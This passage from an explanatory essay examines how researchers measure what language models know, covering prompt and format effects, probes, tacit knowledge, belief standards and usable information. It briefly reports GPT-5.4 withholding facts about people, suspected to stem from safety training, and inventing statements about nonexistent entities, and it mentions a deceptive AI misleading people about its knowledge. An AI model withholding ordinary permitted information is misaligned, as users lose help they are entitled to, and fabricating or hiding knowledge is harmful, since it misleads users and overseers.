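More reasoning made a large difference only for Claude. At low effort, it returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities and gave an average of 11 statements per entity. At high effort, it returned nothing for 15 and gave an average of 23. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extra effort mainly made Claude more willing to state facts. In the experiments on single questions, reasoning instead helped models find particular answers. A model has less need to search for a difficult fact when it can choose which facts to list.

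The output format had a larger effect on GPT-5.4. With the standard prompt, its precision was 70.9% and its coverage about 25%. When the researchers required it to use a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things on web pages, precision rose to 83.9% but coverage fell to 11.7%. DeepSeek V3.2's precision likewise rose from 56.7% to 75.0%, while its coverage fell from about 26% to 12.6%. When the researchers kept the Schema.org format but dropped the fixed list, much of the lost coverage returned.

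The prompt's fixed list excluded most of the relations the models would otherwise have chosen, but the reference triples still included them. The lower coverage therefore doesn't mean that the models could no longer recall the missing facts. The higher precision may also come partly from the list, if its common relations are easier to get right or to find in the documents.

A prompt can also help one model and harm another. An alternative way to prompt a model is to ask first which relations apply to an entity and then about each relation separately. This raised Llama 4 Scout's combined score for precision and coverage from 0.114 to 0.198, but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.366 to 0.296. A ranking of models by how much they know would therefore depend partly on the prompt.

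The figures are more useful for comparing models or settings than for estimating how much any model knows. Twenty web documents contain only about 55% of the information found in fifty, so a true statement may count as unsupported. In a small check, the judge agreed with human ratings 80% of the time. Many of the reference triples are noisy or off-topic, and nobody would expect a model to reproduce all of them.

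A model may also leave out facts that it could easily recall. When asked about 100 people in a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of them, compared with at most 16 out of 100 for any other type of entity. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has trained it to withhold information about people. GPT-5.4 also made up 213 statements about 22 of 100 entities that don't exist, so the length of a list doesn't reliably show whether a model can recall facts about an entity. Direct questions about the 32 people would better show what GPT-5.4 had left out.

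## Is knowledge relative to an evaluator? The argument and the objections

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowing a fact requires believing nothing that contradicts it. The same model, with the same weights, does know it if a correct answer and a sound explanation are enough, because it could list the features that make a platypus a mammal. The contradiction is mild, since plenty of people who know about the platypus would also say that mammals don't lay eggs.

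The evaluators disagreed more about the Volvo B58. Gemma's answer probabilities put three of eight pairs of answers in the right order, while a probe on its activations got all eight right. If nothing in the network makes one of these evaluators the correct one, then "the model knows this fact" is incomplete in the same way as "this powder dissolves", which needs a named liquid because salt, for example, dissolves in water but not in cooking oil. "The fact is here" is also incomplete, because looking for a fact inside a model means looking for whatever makes the model pass some test, and different tests may depend on different parts of the network.

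Knowledge can be relative to an evaluator without being a matter of opinion, because once someone has fully specified the evaluator, the model's weights determine the result, apart from any randomness in sampling. But researchers often change evaluators without saying so. Fierro and colleagues point out that editing studies usually count a model as knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly, but then test an edit on rewordings as well. Giordano and Razniewski observe that the field has no agreed practical definition of a model's knowledge, and describe their own approach, which relies on what models write, as one of several.

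### Noisy measurements of one quantity

Tests of knowledge may disagree because each measures the same underlying quantity with some error, just as two thermometers can disagree without temperature being relative to a thermometer. If so, different tests should mostly agree, and some property of the model should predict its results on new tests.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) offers some support. It counts a fact as accessible if a model correctly answers at least one variant of a question, and the variants include 30 paraphrases. When the researchers changed how the Llama models chose their words, the answers were identical only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. However, such a lenient rule can hide a lot of disagreement. A model with an independent one-in-five chance of answering each paraphrase correctly would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least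 one of the 30 right.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked inside the models. They put 4,411 facts and mathematical problems to 16 models, first in the original form and then reworded, reformatted, with added context or in another language. For each item, they measured how far the hidden state just before the answer moved from its original position, after correcting for shifts common to all items. They divided this by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. If *d* is the result, averaged over the top quarter of the layers, the item's latent state stability is

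$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

so a score of 0.5 means that the state moved as far as the typical distance between two different items.

They then took the items that Qwen2.5 7B had answered correctly in their original form and retested the model on them, using a kind of change that the stability score did not cover. The model got 83.8% of the more stable items right, compared with 66.3% of the less stable ones. One internal measurement therefore predicts results on several tests, as we would expect if the tests have something in common.

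But random error can't explain disagreements that are consistently in the same direction, because it would average out over repeated attempts. In *Inside-Out*, models failed to produce some answers in 1,000 attempts even though a probe ranked those answers first. Nearly every model does worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. The same prompt change raised Llama 4 Scout's score and lowered GPT-5.4's.

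A model can be stable and wrong, so stability isn't the underlying quantity either. In mathematics, Gemma 3 1B had a stability of 0.684 and an accuracy of 2.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B had a stability of 0.565 and an accuracy of 75.6%. Error probably accounts for much of the disagreement between a model's answers to two paraphrases of a question. When a model recognises an answer that it never gives, the two tests are more likely to be measuring different abilities.

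### The model's own reader and ordinary use

The right evaluator might be the network's own later layers, since they read what earlier layers write. One could then say that a state contains a fact only if those layers can extract it. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) argues that a probe should have the same architecture as the part of the model that reads the state, because the probe then measures how much information that part could use.

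The paper contrasts this with older principles of probe design. Some researchers favour linear probes because they think a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer. Others want probes as complex as necessary to measure all the information in a state. Still others take a probe's complexity into account to measure how easily the information can be extracted. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) argue in *Probing artificial neural networks* that researchers should state their goal and choose a probe that suits it.

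A probe that mirrors a model component has its own weights, so it shows what such a component could learn to extract, which may be more than the trained component does extract. The alternative is to run the model and look at its output, so that the model's own later layers extract the information. The result can still depend on how the model is questioned. Using the same layers both times, Gemma strongly preferred "BMW" when it had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, but rated "Volvo Buses" slightly higher when it judged proposed answers.

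Whether a model gives a fact to people who ask for it in ordinary use is a sensible test of knowledge for a product, but it doesn't settle how to elicit the fact, because people use models with and without reasoning, in short questions and long conversations. Giordano and Razniewski also cite evidence that models express different knowledge in response to artificial benchmark requests than to natural ones.

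Other purposes call for other tests. Someone who has removed a dangerous fact from a model needs to know whether a determined attacker can bring it back. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, wanted a definition that would work by inspecting an AI's internals, because a deceptive AI could mislead people about what it knows. A purpose can make one evaluator much better than another, but the people doing the testing choose the purpose.

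### Tacit knowledge and belief

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes a definition of tacit knowledge that doesn't mention a test, adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies's account. For example, two networks might both answer "Paris" to every prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The first has memorised each prompt separately, while the second handles them all through one shared internal part, which Davies calls a causal common factor. By this definition, only the second network has tacit knowledge of where the tower is.

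The philosopher W. V. Quine objected to an earlier theory of tacit knowledge that many different sets of rules can describe the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show which set guides a speaker. Budding answers that intervening on the model can. Altering the shared part changes the answers to all the prompts about the tower, while altering one memorised response changes only that response.

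Whether a network has such a part doesn't depend on what anyone asks it, so this is a serious challenge to the idea that knowledge is relative to an evaluator. But there is little evidence so far that real models have such a part for each fact. Budding relies on the ROME edits, which changed the answers to reworded prompts while leaving most other facts unchanged. The edits would produce the same pattern if the prompts shared only the processing of the tower's name and the edit added a new city at that point. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that causal tracing may miss the relevant part or find only some of it.

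Even with perfect evidence, someone would have to decide which prompts concern the same fact. On Davies's account, whether a network has a common factor depends on which pattern of inputs and outputs we consider. Suppose a network answers every direct question about the tower's location through one part, but answers the reversed question, "Which famous tower is in Paris?", through another. It has a common factor for the direct questions alone, but not for a pattern that includes the reversed question too. Budding grants, in a footnote, that how we describe an internal structure depends partly on the observer's concepts. Still, two researchers who agree on what the fact includes should reach the same verdict whatever probe or prompt they prefer, so tacit knowledge leaves less to the researcher's choice than an ordinary evaluator does.

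Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four requirements for an internal representation of truth to count as a belief. The representation should be accurate about matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation aren't both represented as true, and uniform across subjects such as geography and arithmetic. Finally, the model should use it when generating text. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

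These requirements can disqualify an evaluator. An earlier probe distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. After Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently learned something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. To check whether the model uses a representation, researchers can change it from true to false and see whether the model's judgement of the statement changes too.

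But more than one evaluator could meet these standards, and the standards depend partly on who applies them. Herrmann and Levinstein require a representation to be useful to the interpreter as well as to play the right role in the model, and they accept that whether it meets the uniformity requirement depends on the methods available. For example, if the model represents the truth of simple sentences at one layer and of complex sentences at another, a single-layer probe will find no uniform representation, but a method that predicted the right layer for each sentence might.

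### Facts in rocks and encrypted files

If any evaluator will do, the claim that a model knows a fact becomes trivial. A sufficiently powerful reader could find facts in an encrypted file, or even in a rock. It seems natural to avoid this by measuring the information in an object without mentioning a reader at all, but the usual measure leads to the same trouble. Mutual information is the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

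$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

*H(Y)* is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify *Y*. *H(Y | X)* is the number still needed by someone who has *X* and an unlimited ability to interpret it.

Flint rejected mutual information as a definition of knowledge because even things like rocks have a great deal of it with their surroundings. Light that has bounced off nearby objects leaves tiny traces in a rock's electrons. Counting only information in a digital form, such as the zeros and ones in a computer, excludes the rock, but a video camera that records constantly would then accumulate more knowledge than a person. One could also require that the information guide action, but then a ship's crew who drew an accurate map of a coastline would have accumulated no knowledge if the ship sank before anyone used the map.

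One commenter on Flint's essay accepted that a rock knows about human affairs, at least if we describe the rock particle by particle. Flint replied that the important question is whether a system can act on its information. A robot vacuum cleaner that has filmed people is less worrying than one that has built a working model of human psychology, even if the footage contains enough data to build such a model.

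Another commenter argued that matter represents facts only within some interpretative frame, which is close to saying that knowledge is relative to an evaluator. Flint asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode.

In a language model, mutual information can't even distinguish one layer from another. The name "Eiffel Tower" determines the city, so a reader that could compute anything could get "Paris" from the prompt before the model had processed it. By a theorem known as the data processing inequality, no function *t* of the prompt can have more mutual information with the city than the prompt itself has:

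$$I(t(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y)$$

Every layer that preserves the name has the same amount of information about the fact, and so does an untrained network that preserves the name. By this measure, the fact is in all of them, and in the question too.

### Limiting the reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a chosen family of readers, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that a reader *f* gives to the answer *y* after seeing *x*. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that readers in the family can reach, where a reader's penalty is high if it gave the right answer a low probability:

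$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

Usable information is the amount by which seeing *X* lowers this uncertainty, compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

In a small example, a network's lower layer represents each of four equally common landmarks with two numbers, and the next layer multiplies those two numbers together.

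| Landmark | City | State in the lower layer | State in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | Paris | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Louvre | Paris | (-1, -1) | 1 |
| Colosseum | Rome | (1, -1) | -1 |
| Trevi Fountain | Rome | (-1, 1) | -1 |

Without information from either layer, the best prediction gives each city 50%, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. In the lower layer, no weighted sum of the two numbers separates Paris from Rome, and the best linear classifier still gives each city 50%. The usable information is therefore 1 - 1 = 0 bits. In the next layer, a linear classifier can bring the probability of the right city as close to 100% as we like, so the usable information is 1 - 0 = 1 bit. The mutual information is one bit in both layers.

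Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. A reader with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover a message from its encrypted form, so the two versions have the same mutual information with anything we might want to predict. An ordinary language program can use the plain text but gets almost nothing from the encrypted version.

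Usable information excludes the rock and the encrypted file for any realistic family of readers. It also makes "where" a sensible question again, because we can ask at which layer a given family first gets a given amount of information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative", and the layer depends on the family. In the example, a reader that could multiply two numbers would have found the city one layer earlier. If every family can at least learn how common each city is, enlarging the family never lowers the usable information in a state, so the layer that first reaches the chosen amount either stays the same or moves earlier.

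This also suggests an answer to Flint's question about the alien artefact. Many readers of modest power could extract the facts from the artefact, while only an extremely powerful reader could extract much from the rock. This difference is objective, even though describing it involves readers.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the amount of usable information *X* provides about *Y* can differ from the amount *Y* provides about *X*. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish naming the city when given the tower from naming the tower when given the city.

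The formula averages over many cases, but it can also be applied to a single case. If the best reader gives "Paris" a probability of 50% without the Eiffel Tower's hidden state and 90% with it, the state provides $\log_2(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.85$ bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* points out that the value can be negative, which means the reader would have done better without the state.

Researchers have to estimate usable information from a limited number of examples, and a very flexible family may overfit them. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the likely error. This limit typically halves when the number of examples quadruples, and it is larger for more flexible families.

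### When the evaluator supplies the fact

A reader with limited computing power can still contain the fact itself. A program that prints "Paris" whenever the prompt contains "Eiffel" needs hardly any computation. A family of readers that includes this program can get the tower's location from the prompt alone, without using the language model.

Researchers can guard against this by keeping the evaluator the same and changing the model. The optimised prompts failed such a check when they scored 19.9% on a network with random weights, which contained no facts. Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise, and using invented people prevents both probes and translators from relying on real-world facts.

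Another safeguard is to credit a hidden state only for the information it adds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes a conditional measure of the information that a family can use in one variable beyond what it can use in another. For landmarks, researchers could compare a reader given only the name with one given both the name and the hidden state. The program that prints "Paris" would then earn no credit for the state, because it needs only the name.

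Each control rules out only some explanations. A model with random weights lacks the facts, but it also lacks every other ability that comes from training. A probe might therefore fail on it but succeed on a trained model by recognising French-sounding names, even if the trained model doesn't know where the landmark is. The cleanest comparison would use two models trained on the same text, except that one model's text places the tower in Rome. If the same evaluator reported "Paris" for one model and "Rome" for the other, the difference would have to come from the models. Training a large model twice for this test would be impractical, but researchers can do it with small models and invented facts.

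### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The table lists their versions and shows where each needs an evaluator.

| Definition | Requirements for a model | What the evaluator has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | The fact is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | How to measure belief, and which consequences to test |
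| Justified true belief (Nozick) | The fact is true, and the model believes it with some justification | How to measure belief, and what counts as a justification |
| Knowledge as a basic concept (Williamson) | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | How to draw out the fact, if the bank is whatever the model writes |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | The fact is true, and the model believes it only because of an aim at the truth | How to measure belief, and how to identify its cause |
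| Predictive accuracy (Austin) | The model probably has a true belief in the fact and in its relevant consequences | What is relevant, and how probable is enough |

The predictive definition depends most explicitly on an evaluator, since relevance may mean relevance to a particular task. Under this definition, as under justified true belief, the model knows that platypuses are mammals despite its answer about eggs. Requiring true belief in all of a fact's consequences is much stricter, but nobody can test them all, so any real test has to use a sample.

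Belief also requires an evaluator. Fierro and colleagues say that a model believes a statement if its confidence in that statement is high compared with the alternatives. Someone therefore has to choose the alternatives, a confidence measure and a threshold, much as the pairwise definition in *Inside-Out* requires a list of candidate answers and a scoring method.

A knowledge bank could make the evaluator unnecessary if it were a separate component from which anyone could read the model's facts. Fierro and colleagues knew of no study that had identified such a component in an ordinary language model. If the bank is just whatever the model writes, the verdict on whether the model knows a fact changes whenever a different prompt changes its answer.

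The virtue definition depends on what caused the belief, and therefore on how the model works rather than on which question someone asks. It resembles tacit knowledge in this respect. The virtue definition also excludes lucky guesses, such as inferring from a French title that somebody died in France. It is hard to test because researchers would have to distinguish recall from guessing inside the network. Fierro and colleagues mention a study that made a start on this by discarding facts that a model could predict without essential parts of the question.

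Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The virtue definition had the most support, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing. Of the philosophers, 60% disagreed with the predictive definition, although it is close to how researchers test models in practice. Fierro and colleagues had described such knowledge as "useful" in the survey, and they suspect that this word misled some respondents. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.
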